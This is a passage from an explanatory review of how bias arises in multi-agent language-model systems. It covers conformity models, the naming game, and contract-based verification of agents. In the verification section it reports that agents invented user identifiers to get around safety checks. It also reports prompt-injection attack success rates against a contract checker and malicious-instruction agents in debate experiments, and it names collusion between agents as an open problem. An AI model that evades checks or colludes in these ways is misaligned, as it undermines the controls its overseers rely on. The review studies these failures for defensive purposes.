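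A better prediction would account for how the models' errors overlap. Suppose each of three models judges 80% of men and 80% of women correctly. If all three are wrong about the same men, a majority vote also judges 80% of men correctly. If each is wrong about a different fifth of the women, at least two models are right about every woman, so the vote judges all women correctly. The vote then has an accuracy gap of 20 points between women and men, even though none of the models has a gap on its own.

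This gap can appear without any persuasion, and anyone with the models' separate answers for each person could calculate it in advance. Madigan and colleagues had those answers, since each model had judged the same 488 people alone. If a majority vote of those answers closely matched the groups' decisions, the groups' bias could be predicted from their members' separate answers. Any difference would show how much the discussion added.

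To predict that addition, a tester would need to test how each model responds to its peers. The tester could show a model a person's record with invented answers from other agents, and measure how often it changes its answer for men and for women. The result could depend heavily on how readily models conform, since *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a collective bias appears once conformity passes a critical threshold.

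The paper's warning still holds in a weaker form. A bank that knows only the average gaps of three models can't tell whether their discussion will be somewhat more or less biased than each of them. The experiment doesn't show that discussion often causes large increases in bias, or that a more informative test of the individual models would fail.

### Agents that speak for a social group

Stereotypes are easier to trace through a discussion than gaps in accuracy, because a tester can mark each answer as biased or not. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) marked answers this way on 1,100 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 1,508 each from the stereotype benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. They gave every question three choices. The text doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown", and each of the other two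 reflects a stereotype.

In the main experiment, two agents answered separately and then spent up to four turns exchanging answers and reasons. Some pairs had no assigned identity. In others, each agent spoke for a social group, either one from the question or an unrelated one. The agents were also told to cooperate, to debate by criticising each other's reasoning, or to compete by stressing that their own answer was better.

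Nguyen and colleagues use three measures to track bias through a conversation. The emergence rate for a turn is the share of conversations in which the first biased answer appears at that turn. The propagation rate is the share of agents that switch to a biased answer that has already appeared, out of those that could have switched. The amplification rate is the number of biased agents at a given turn divided by the number at the start.

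The overall measure, robustness, is the share of conversations that end without a stereotype. The table shows robustness for GPT-4.1 mini on the BBQ questions. In the last column, the lone agent represents both groups in the question.

| | No assigned identity | Speaking for groups in the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 0.913 | 0.758 |
| Two agents, cooperating | 0.915 | 0.706 |
| Two agents, debating | 0.906 | 0.594 |
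| Two agents, competing | 0.858 | 0.115 |

Without assigned identities, cooperation and debate made almost no difference. Each figure in that column has a standard error of about 0.01, so a change from 0.913 to 0.906 could be chance. Weaker models did worse. When two Llama 3.1 8B agents cooperated without identities, robustness fell from 0.612 to 0.550 on BBQ and from 0.704 to 0.552 on StereoSet.

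The drop to 0.115 came from combining identities with competition. An agent that speaks for one of the two groups and has to insist on its own answer has little reason to settle on "unknown". This is a reason not to give agents such instructions, but an employer or a bank would rarely tell its agents to argue for an ethnic group. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that identities could represent specialisms, such as an agent with access to medical papers, but they didn't test whether specialists defend their field in the same way.

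When GPT-4.1 mini agents spoke for the groups in BBQ questions, over 86% of biased conversations had their first biased answer before the agents talked to each other. A tester could find most of this bias by running each agent alone with its assigned identity. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to in-group favouritism, because the agents often considered only their own group's point of view. Identities may also matter once the agents talk, since *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2026) found that agents conform more to others with the same persona.

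Readers may draw different conclusions from this paper depending on which version they see. In the abstract first posted in October 2025, Nguyen and colleagues reported that groups were generally less robust than single agents, but that cooperation and debate could reduce amplification. In the abstract of a later version, they instead emphasize that communication can produce an emergence rate of up to 70%, spread bias to more than 80% of agents and amplify it more than threefold. These figures are upper limits from a range of settings, so they neither contradict the milder results from the original experiment nor describe a typical discussion.

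The threefold figure has the same weakness as the tenfold one, because it depends on how few agents were biased at the start. In a group of 16, going from one biased agent to three is a threefold increase. Going from eight to 16 is only a twofold increase, although four times as many agents became biased.

In the later version, Nguyen and colleagues also gave one or more agents without identities a malicious instruction to favour or harm a particular group. With Llama 3.1 8B, two such agents out of 16 were enough to reduce robustness noticeably, while GPT-4o mini stayed relatively stable. Of the five defences they tried, adding more agents without identities worked best, though Llama remained vulnerable.

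### Opposed agents who reach a fairer result

Giving agents opposing views doesn't always make the outcome worse. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, two agents negotiated over three rounds about how to divide scarce hospital resources (in one example, three intensive-care beds and two ventilators) among eight patients. One agent received documents on an ethical framework, such as giving priority to the worst off. The other either received no special instructions or was given a prompt or documents that favoured certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need.

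Neither agent's own allocation was adequate, but their joint allocation could satisfy fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. The first agent won back resources for some of the patients whom a biased opponent had neglected. This reduced the bias in the result without removing it, and the first agent usually didn't convert the opponent.

How much fairer the result was depends on the criterion. The experiment used a separate measure for each of six ethical frameworks, and the researchers deliberately chose a problem in which no allocation is best under all six. For instance, a compromise that helps the worst-off patient may save fewer lives in total.

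## Groups of models that conform to one another

Conformity is the degree to which an agent moves towards the answers it sees other agents give. If it is strong enough, a group can turn a preference that most tests would miss into near-unanimous agreement. Maya Okawa's *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* explains this with equations that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours.

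Suppose a group has to give a task to either John or Jane. Count each vote for John as +1 and each vote for Jane as −1, and let m(t) be the average vote in round t. An even split gives 0, and an average of 0.03 means that 51.5% of the agents chose John. In a large group where everyone sees everyone else's answers, the next average is

m(t+1) = tanh[β(J m(t) + h)]

h is each agent's own lean, which is positive if the agent favours John. J, the coupling, is the weight an agent gives to the others' average answer. β is the inverse of the noise. When β is high, agents nearly always choose the option supported by their own lean and their peers' answers combined, and when it is low, they choose almost at random. tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1 and hardly changes small numbers.

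An agent on its own has no peers to follow, so its average is tanh(βh). The table shows where an agent or a group eventually settles when βh = 0.03.

| | βJ | Average vote | Share choosing John |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent alone | none | 0.03 | 51.5% |
| Group with weak conformity | 0.5 | 0.06 | 53% |
| Group with strong conformity | 1.5 | 0.87 | 93.5% |

An isolated test would give the same result for a member of either group. It would also need about 8,700 answers to reliably distinguish a 51.5% preference from an even split.

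### The critical point

While m is small, tanh makes almost no difference, so each round multiplies the group's current average by βJ and then adds βh. With βJ = 0.5, each increase is half the one before (0.03 + 0.015 + 0.0075 + …), and the average levels off at 0.06. With βJ = 1.5, the average grows from 0.03 to 0.07, 0.14, 0.24, 0.37, 0.52 and 0.67 over seven rounds, then levels off at 0.87.

The change from shrinking to growing happens at βJ = 1. Physicists call an abrupt change like this a phase transition. Iron goes through one when it cools enough to become magnetic.

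Above the critical point, a group would reach strong agreement even if its members had no lean, but chance would decide which option it chose. Chance still matters when the lean is weak. With βh = 0.03 and βJ = 1.5, the average vote can also settle at −0.84, where almost every member chooses Jane, if it falls below about −0.06 early on.

Small groups often start on the wrong side of that line. If N agents have no real preference, their average vote typically strays from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.32 for ten agents and 0.03 for a thousand. In the example, the first vote would fall below −0.06 about a third of the time with ten agents, a sixth with a hundred, and 0.2% with a thousand. Because of this randomness, groups of three to ten agents, the usual size in debates between language models, change gradually as βJ rises past 1 rather than going through a sharp phase transition.

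Okawa's version for debates also assumes that each extra visible peer adds to the pressure to conform. The critical point is then roughly where

λ × z / T = 1

Here λ is the weight an agent gives to each peer, z is the number of peers whose answers it sees, and T is the noise. If λ is 0.2 and T is 1, an agent that sees four peers is below the critical point and one that sees six is above it. A developer could therefore weaken conformity by showing each agent fewer answers.

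### Testing the equation

Okawa tested the theory on choices with no right answer. Groups of agents chose between the letters O and I, or decided whether John or Jane should do a task such as arranging food and drink. After each round, each agent saw the others' answers and updated its own. Okawa could add a bias of any size toward one option through a setting in the models' software.

The noise in these experiments came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At low temperatures, even a weak lean led to near-unanimous agreement. Agreement weakened at higher temperatures and also, as the equation predicts, when each agent saw fewer answers.

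Many of these results measure the size of the majority but not which candidate it chose. By that measure, groups that unanimously chose John in half their decisions and Jane in the other half would get the highest possible score, although they favoured neither overall. Eleven agents who each chose by tossing a coin would score 0.25 on average. A high score therefore shows that the agents agreed strongly, but their choice could be arbitrary rather than a consistent preference for men or women.

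Okawa also fitted the equation to the changes between rounds, which gives separate estimates of a model's lean and its conformity. Llama models and the base version of Qwen had almost no gender lean but conformed noticeably. DeepSeek V3 conformed the most. The GPT models had negative estimated conformity, meaning they tended to move away from the majority.

### Share portfolios and judgements of answers

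Two further experiments used more realistic tasks, each with seven rounds of discussion and temperatures up to 1.5. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each planned how to invest $10,000. Bias was measured by the share of the money in American assets, and performance by the return above that of a global index fund. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged 148 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Bias meant preferring the answer from the judge's own model, and performance meant agreeing with human judges.

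At temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled on a biased answer within a round or two and performed worse. Groups at higher temperatures were less biased and performed better, but the bias remained large. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the investment agents put about 92% of the money into American assets. A neutral portfolio would also hold mostly American shares, which make up more than half of the world market by value, but 92% is still a heavy concentration.

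The performance measures have weaknesses too. The returns cover only five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, and Okawa acknowledges that this makes them sensitive to short-term market movements. GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, so as a judge it may prefer its own answers partly because they are better. The same preference in GPT-3.5 is clearer evidence of bias.

Okawa then mixed agents with different temperatures, which should smooth the group's response because some agents follow the majority more readily than others. The table compares these groups with groups whose agents all had a temperature of 1.5.

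| | Same temperature | Mixed temperatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portfolios: bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Portfolios: return above the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judges: bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judges: agreement with people | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four results moved in the desired direction, but each change could easily be due to chance. If the margins are independent standard errors, the drop in portfolio bias is about 1.5 standard errors and the other three changes are about half a standard error each.

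### Why temperature is a poor stand-in for noise

The equation treats β as 1/T, and β multiplies both the agent's own lean and its conformity. Lowering the temperature therefore makes an agent more biased even when it works alone. A model that chooses John 51.5% of the time at a temperature of 1 would choose John about 65% of the time at 0.1, and every time close to zero. A group of such agents would look strongly biased at low temperatures even if they never saw one another's answers.

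This explanation is more plausible for the GPT models because their coupling is negative, meaning that an agent tends to move away from the majority. That should weaken the group's lean, yet GPT-4.1 Nano agents agreed strongly at low temperatures. Low temperature may have sharpened each agent's own preference enough to produce much of that agreement.

Comparing the first round with later ones at the same temperature is a better test, because agents answer the first round alone. Bias did rise after that round in the realistic tasks, so temperature can't be the whole explanation. But the later prompts also included an instruction to revise answers "based on others' opinions", which encourages some conformity, and *The PIMMUR Principles* found that prompts often steer simulations in this way. A control group that revised its answers without seeing anyone else's would show how much of the rise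 came from seeing other agents' answers.

Temperature also acts on each word, while the equation describes a single choice between two options. For a one-letter answer, the two are nearly the same. But a portfolio has many words, including the names of five assets and the amount to invest in each, so temperature can affect its share of American assets in ways the equation doesn't describe.

### Mixing different models

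Mixing models gave clearer results than mixing temperatures. Okawa formed groups of three agents from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, all at a temperature of 1.2, and varied the added lean. The final average vote ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when all three agents were the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups.

In the theory, each model has its own response to the group, and the next vote is the average of these responses:

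m(t+1) = (1/N) × Σ tanh[β(Jᵢ m(t) + hᵢ)], summed over the N agents

In mixed groups, opposite leans partly cancel, and a model that conforms less slows the growth of a majority. Okawa estimated each model's lean and conformity from the single-model groups alone, and predictions based on those estimates closely matched the mixed groups' votes.

Mixing different models helps less when they are biased in the same direction. Bone and colleagues tested ten models from ten developers, and most of them shifted against older applicants after post-training. A group of those models would have little to offset the shared bias.

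### The naming game

Okawa's equation gives every agent a fixed preference. But a model's preference may depend on what has happened so far, and a group can then develop a preference that its members don't show at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* using the naming game, a standard experiment on how groups come to share a convention.

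In each step, the software picks two agents at random and each chooses a name from a list, without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five interactions, including both players' choices and its own score. The prompt describes a game with one other player and doesn't mention a wider group, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but aren't told to agree as a group.

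Ashery and colleagues ran the game with four models, usually in groups of 24 identical agents, with ten letters as the possible names. Every group eventually agreed on one letter. If no letter had an advantage, each would have won about a tenth of the time, but some won far more often, and the favourites differed between models.

Individual bias was measured from the letters that agents chose in their first interaction, when their memory was empty. When the whole alphabet was available, some agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the groups. With a list of ten letters that left out A, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no statistically significant preference in their first choices, but groups of them still favoured particular letters.

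The researchers then reduced the list to Q and M to follow the process step by step. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which isn't significantly different from half. Averaged over the possible histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time in the second interaction and 56.3% in the third, a preference far too large to be chance.

An agent usually repeated a name that had just worked and switched to its partner's name after a failure. But it didn't apply these habits equally to Q and M. The table compares pairs of histories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped.

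| First two interactions | Chance of M if the last partner chose M | Chance of Q if the last partner chose Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two failures | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Match, then failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failure, then match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If the agent treated the letters alike, the two figures in each row would be equal. The top row accounts for nearly four-fifths of the preference for M at the third choice. Once M is slightly more common, agents encounter it and succeed with it more often, until the whole group uses it.

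Other pairs of letters gave similar results. For every pair and every model tested, agents favoured one of the two letters by their third interaction.

A second experiment showed that a group can abandon a convention. Ashery and colleagues started with groups that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of added agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on the letter they favoured less switched to the other without any added agents.

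### How the size of the group matters

The same researchers and a fourth colleague later varied the size of the group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used eleven pairs of socially charged words, such as "man" and "woman", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. (Flint is the Ashery of the earlier paper.)

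Running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much, so the researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory. With two words and five remembered interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities. The results closely matched those of groups that called the language models directly.

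In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It magnified some of them. Llama and GPT agents already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups chose "Mexican" more often than individuals did.
- It created new ones. Agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- It reversed others. Agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

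The direction also depended on the model. Agents' initial preferences between "her" and "his" were nearly identical across the four models, but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while groups of GPT and Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT groups chose "African" over "White" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and practically 100% with a thousand. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with three agents would have missed it.

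Chance explains much of this pattern. In a small group, a few chance matches can make either word dominant before the agents' habits have much effect. In a large group, these matches average out, so even a slight bias in how agents respond decides the result. The same happens in Okawa's equation, where large groups rarely start on the wrong side of the line.

To describe very large groups, Flint and colleagues tracked the share of agents with each possible memory:

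dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The minus term counts agents who leave memory k, and the sum counts those who arrive at it. For most words and models, the equation leads to complete agreement on the word that large groups favour. In a few cases it doesn't; for example, large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "old" or "young".

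In Okawa's equation, a group with a fixed lean and positive coupling can magnify a preference, but it can't consistently create one from nothing or reverse one. Flint and colleagues point out that the standard mathematical version of the naming game has the same limit, and that groups of language models can create and reverse preferences because the models change their behaviour according to what they remember.

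These results measure which option the agents lean toward, not whether they treat demographic groups differently. Agents that agree on the word "gay", for example, haven't treated gay people any better or worse. The agents were also all copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. For discussions among three to five models, like those in the income and credit study, the relevant results are those for small groups, where the effect was often modest.

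### Whether the models already knew the game

Language models were probably trained on descriptions of experiments like the naming game, so they might be repeating known results. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the study by Ashery and colleagues. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one option.

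Barrie and Törnberg also argued that agreement was built into the simulation. After a match, the software narrows an agent's list of names to the one that matched, which makes future matches on that name more likely.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that this rule is a standard part of the game and doesn't guarantee general agreement. Different pairs can match on different names, and if they all stuck to their first match, the group would never agree. They also asked each model five times whether it was playing against one player or a population. The models always answered one player, so the agents were probably not following a remembered script about how populations behave.

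The objection is stronger against the finding that groups reach agreement than against the finding that they favour particular words. Knowing that players usually settle on one option gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. Barrie and Törnberg hardly discuss the finding about favoured words. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that the favoured word differs between models and that groups can abandon an established convention. A single remembered outcome would not explain either of these results.

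### Agents with an empty memory

The reply doesn't settle whether the agents were unbiased. Flint Ashery and colleagues write that collective bias appears even when agents "are tested to be unbiased in isolation", but they tested only each agent's first choice. An agent can be neutral when its memory is empty and still favour M once it has a history.

The researchers' own data show that this happened. A tester needs only one agent and an invented history to find that Llama 3.1 follows a partner to M more readily than to Q after two failures. The group supplied such histories, but the agent was already disposed to respond to them unequally. By this broader standard, the agents were biased from the start, and the researchers tested for individual bias in the wrong conditions.

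A simpler explanation would be that Llama 3.1 had an initial preference for M that was too small to detect. The first test can't rule this out, because a rate of 50.8% in 10,000 choices is compatible with a true rate of nearly 52%. But the second choice leaned slightly towards Q before the third leaned clearly towards M, so magnifying an initial preference doesn't explain the result well, and it can't explain the reversals at all.

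The later study provides the strongest evidence that the bias was present in individual agents. Flint and colleagues call a model neutral if its probability of choosing either option with an empty memory is within roughly 0.7 percentage points of 50%. That standard is strict, but it covers only one of the 1,365 possible memories. When they gave simulated agents the measured probabilities for all 1,365 memories, the simulations reproduced the groups' preferences, including those that hadn't appeared in the first choice.

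Ashery and colleagues are still right that this bias is "not easily deducible" from isolated agents. A tester would have to know which histories the group will produce and then calculate how hundreds of small differences combine over many rounds. This is possible for a game with two words and a memory of five interactions. But a hiring agent that remembers its colleagues' written comments on past applicants could have far more histories than anyone could test. An audit that starts a new session for each applicant would test only how the agent behaves with an empty memory.

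## What compositional verification can guarantee

Compositional verification proves properties of a whole system from its components' contracts, which state what each component assumes and guarantees. It does not require testing an agent on every input and history it might encounter, which would be impossible.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Suppose component 1 guarantees G whenever A holds, and component 2 guarantees P whenever G holds. If component 1 feeds component 2, the pair guarantees P whenever A holds:

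(A ⇒ G) and (G ⇒ P), so (A ⇒ P)

Computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning for programs that run at the same time and affect one another. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) covers programs that communicate only through messages, and describes each one by a pair of assertions. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) covers programs that share memory. Its "rely-condition" states what a programmer may assume about interference from other programs, and its "guarantee-condition" limits the interference that the program itself may cause. Earlier methods checked for interference only after the parts were complete, so a failed check could invalidate finished work. With Jones's conditions, a programmer can build one part from its specification alone.

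One of Jones's examples is a function that finds the smallest number in a set, and its contract assumes that the set isn't empty. Suppose a hiring program uses this function to find out when an applicant first had a job.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component 1 | The application lists at least one job with a start year | The output is the set of all start years in the application |
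| Component 2 | The set isn't empty | The output is the smallest number in the set |
| Both in a row | The application lists at least one job with a start year | The output is the year in which the earliest listed job began |

The proof requires three checks, all of which succeed here. The overall assumption implies component 1's assumption, component 1's guarantee implies component 2's assumption, and the two guarantees together imply the overall result.

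The assumption fails for a school leaver who has never had a job. Component 2 receives an empty set and might crash or return 0, which a later component could treat as two thousand years of experience. Both components still satisfy their contracts, because neither contract covers this case.

### Components that rely on each other

Contracts between agents in a discussion can be circular, because each agent relies on the others. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) uses two tiny programs to show when circular contracts work. One program controls a number c and keeps copying d into it, while the other controls d and keeps copying c into it, with both numbers starting at 0.

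Suppose each program guarantees that its number will stay at 0 as long as the other's does. Together they keep both numbers at 0, because the first program to change its number would violate its guarantee while the other's number was still 0. Now suppose each program guarantees instead that its number will eventually be 1 if the other's will. Both programs meet this guarantee too, yet both numbers stay at 0 forever.

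"Always 0" is a safety property, meaning any violation happens at a definite moment. Circular contracts work for safety properties if each component keeps its guarantee for one step longer than its assumption has held. Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem of this kind. They also credit Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1984) with first writing such contracts in temporal logic, a notation for statements using words like "always" and "eventually".

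Guarantees about eventual results need an extra requirement when components depend on each other in a circle, because all the assumptions in the circle can fail together. *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) requires that in every possible run, at least one condition in each circle holds.

Two hiring agents could safely use the first kind of promise. If each agent mentions an applicant's age only after the other has done so, neither ever mentions it. But if each promises to correct an unfair score if the other eventually does so, both can leave the score as it is.

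### Contracts that hold most of the time

A language model can rarely guarantee anything in every case, so its contract usually has to be probabilistic. If Fᵢ is the event that component i breaks its contract, then for five components

Pr(at least one fails) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … + Pr(F₅)

If each of the five components fails at most 1% of the time, at least one of them fails at most 5% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. The worst case is exactly 5%, when the failures never coincide. Independent failures would give 4.9%, so assuming independence would barely lower the bound.

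*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using bounds like this for agents. Its example is a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the language model's plan against the instructions and the care home's policies. The second estimates the state of the building from sensor data and decides whether the robot may act there. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If the second or third layer fails, the first makes a new plan.

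The robot operates in a closed loop, because its actions change what its sensors detect next. If a learned vision model estimates the state of the building and is wrong 1% of the time, the upper bound on the chance of at least one error is 30% after 30 estimates. After 100 estimates it reaches 100% and is useless. Bensalem and colleagues present the robot as an illustration and haven't built it. The bound also grows with each turn in a discussion between agents. Three agents that each speak in five rounds have 15 chances to fail, so a 1% failure rate per turn gives a bound of 15%.

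As with the ratios of hiring screens, the 1% has to describe the inputs that a component actually receives inside the system.

A correct bound on a pipeline's overall failure rate can still allow a large disparity between groups. If the pipeline fails for 5% of applicants and 10% of applicants are over 55, all the failures could fall on applicants over 55, affecting half of them. A contract can prevent this by limiting the failure rate within each group. Five components that each fail for at most 1% of every group will together fail for at most 5% of every group. Even then, the disparity can be large when few people are accepted. If a pipeline without errors would accept 10% of each group, errors affecting 5% of each group could leave one group's acceptance rate at 5% and the other's at 15%.

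### A contract for a fair stage

A contract can also directly set a minimum ratio between the groups' pass rates. Let ρᵢ be the women's pass rate at stage i divided by the men's, counting only people who reach that stage. Under the contract, ρᵢ is at least r for any pool of applicants that meets assumption A.

Since ratios multiply along a row of screens, five stages with this contract have a final ratio of

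ρ₁ × ρ₂ × ρ₃ × ρ₄ × ρ₅ ≥ r⁵

If the five stages share the allowance equally, each needs a ratio of at least 0.8^(1/5), or about 0.956, to keep the final ratio at 0.8 or above. An employer could instead let a well-justified skills test go as low as 0.85, but the other four stages would then each need at least about 0.985. To protect men as well, the contract would need an upper limit on each ratio.

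The difficult part is A. Suppose an earlier model has labelled every résumé "strong" or "mixed", and stage 2 passes 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the mixed ones, regardless of gender. If s_w and s_m are the shares of women and men in the pool with strong résumés, then

ρ₂ = (0.3 + 0.5 × s_w) / (0.3 + 0.5 × s_m)

Let A be the condition that s_w is no more than 2.5 percentage points below s_m. The ratio is then lowest when 2.5% of the men and none of the women have strong résumés, which gives 0.3 / 0.3125 = 0.96. Stage 2 therefore meets its contract with r = 0.956.

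Suppose stage 1 passes men and women at the same rate, but 60% of the men it passes have strong résumés and only 40% of the women do. Stage 2 then passes 60% of the men it receives and 50% of the women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.83. If the other three stages each have a ratio of 0.956, the ratio for the whole pipeline is 0.73.

The proof fails at the step that replaces ρ₂ with r, because that step is valid only for a pool that meets A. Stage 1 kept its promise about the ratio, but that promise doesn't imply anything about how many strong résumés each group has left. Every stage except the last therefore has to guarantee both its own ratio and that the people it passes on meet the next stage's assumption. (Robust cohort selection does something similar when it makes hiring fair under a whole family of later promotion rules.)

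An employer could easily check this version of A by counting labels. But if stage 2 read the whole résumé, A would have to cover everything in it that might affect stage 2's decision.

### Why a single run can't show bias

Most software contracts concern one run at a time. The log of one run is enough to prove that an agent issued a refund before anyone approved it, but proving that a screening step treats similar people differently requires comparing more than one run.

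A contract that only lists which single runs are permitted cannot express individual fairness, which compares at least two runs, or group fairness, which concerns a whole population. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified. If the contract permits rejecting Ana and also permits accepting Ben, it permits a screen that always rejects Ana and accepts Ben. It can rule out that screen only by forbidding one of the two decisions outright, although either could be part of a fair system. Computer scientists call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties.

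A verifier can turn a comparison of two runs into a contract on a single run by running two copies of the screen side by side, one with Ana's application and the other with Ben's, and treating the pair as one program. This program is much larger, because if one copy has 1,000 possible states, the pair has a million. The method also works best when the screen always gives the same answer to the same application. A language model may not, so a tester has to compare probabilities, and distinguishing a 60% chance from a 50% chance takes nearly 400 runs for each applicant.

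Even a single run of an agent is hard to verify at a realistic scale. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while long software tasks can involve hundreds. Checking a fixed workflow is much easier. AgentProof, a tool they describe, can check a workflow with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. When its developers tried it on 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy about requiring human approval. An employer could use such a tool to check that every rejection goes through a person, but it can't handle plans that an agent makes as it works.

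Verifying group fairness takes data on many people. Suppose each of five stages passes half the people who reach it and treats the groups equally. To show that one stage's ratio is above 0.956, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, an auditor needs about 6,200 people from each group. That result covers only one pool, but the contract must hold for every pool that meets A. Showing directly that the whole pipeline's ratio is above 0.8 takes about 7,900 applicants from each group. Contracts therefore don't reduce the data needed for an employer who builds one pipeline and never changes it. They are more useful when a vendor sells the same screen to many employers, or when an employer replaces one stage and wants to keep the results for the rest.

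An employer could also treat the whole pool as one long run and have software monitor the ratio as decisions come in. But if the software blocked rejections of women whenever their ratio fell too low, it would enforce the group condition by violating individual fairness, because the next woman facing rejection would pass regardless of her qualifications.

### Contracts on what an agent does

Contracts for language-model agents already work well for rules about single runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls, the requests through which it acts on other software. A contract might allow refunds only after approval and only up to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. A language model helps write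 the contracts and people review them, but ordinary software does the checking, so the same record always gets the same verdict.

ContrAgent was tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The company's rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% |
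| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker version of Gemini, putting the rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's protection doesn't depend on how well the agent follows instructions.

The guarantee depends on having the right contracts. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 23 models, ContrAgent caught about 75% of the unsafe ones. They attribute nearly all the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. In a test of attacks hidden in text that the agent reads, ContrAgent reduced the success rate against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across all the models tested, most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call. Some only changed the agent's reply, for example.

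Counting broken rules can also be misleading. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but never without breaking a rule. The most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts while following the remaining rules rose from zero to 19–59%.

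An employer could use such contracts to stop a hiring agent from opening the applicant's date-of-birth field, or to require human approval before a rejection. Every run could comply with the contract and most rejections could still fall on one group. The agent might also estimate age another way, such as from a graduation year. Dantas and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of customer-service agents. The checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were both safe and correct, partly because agents invented user identifiers to get around the checks.

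ContrAgent supervises each agent separately, and Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work. Dantas and colleagues also list multi-agent verification as an open problem, because checking agents one by one can miss patterns such as collusion and cascading failures. They found no existing approach that is reliable, complete and scalable, captures the intended meaning of the rules, and lets agents finish their work. They rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak, because each claim rests on one or two studies.

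### Checks that miss what matters

A chain of contracts works only if each guarantee holds when the next component relies on it. When a component is a language model, the surrounding program has to check the reply to make sure the guarantee holds. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well programs do this in 40 popular open-source agent systems. The study found 496 places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply.

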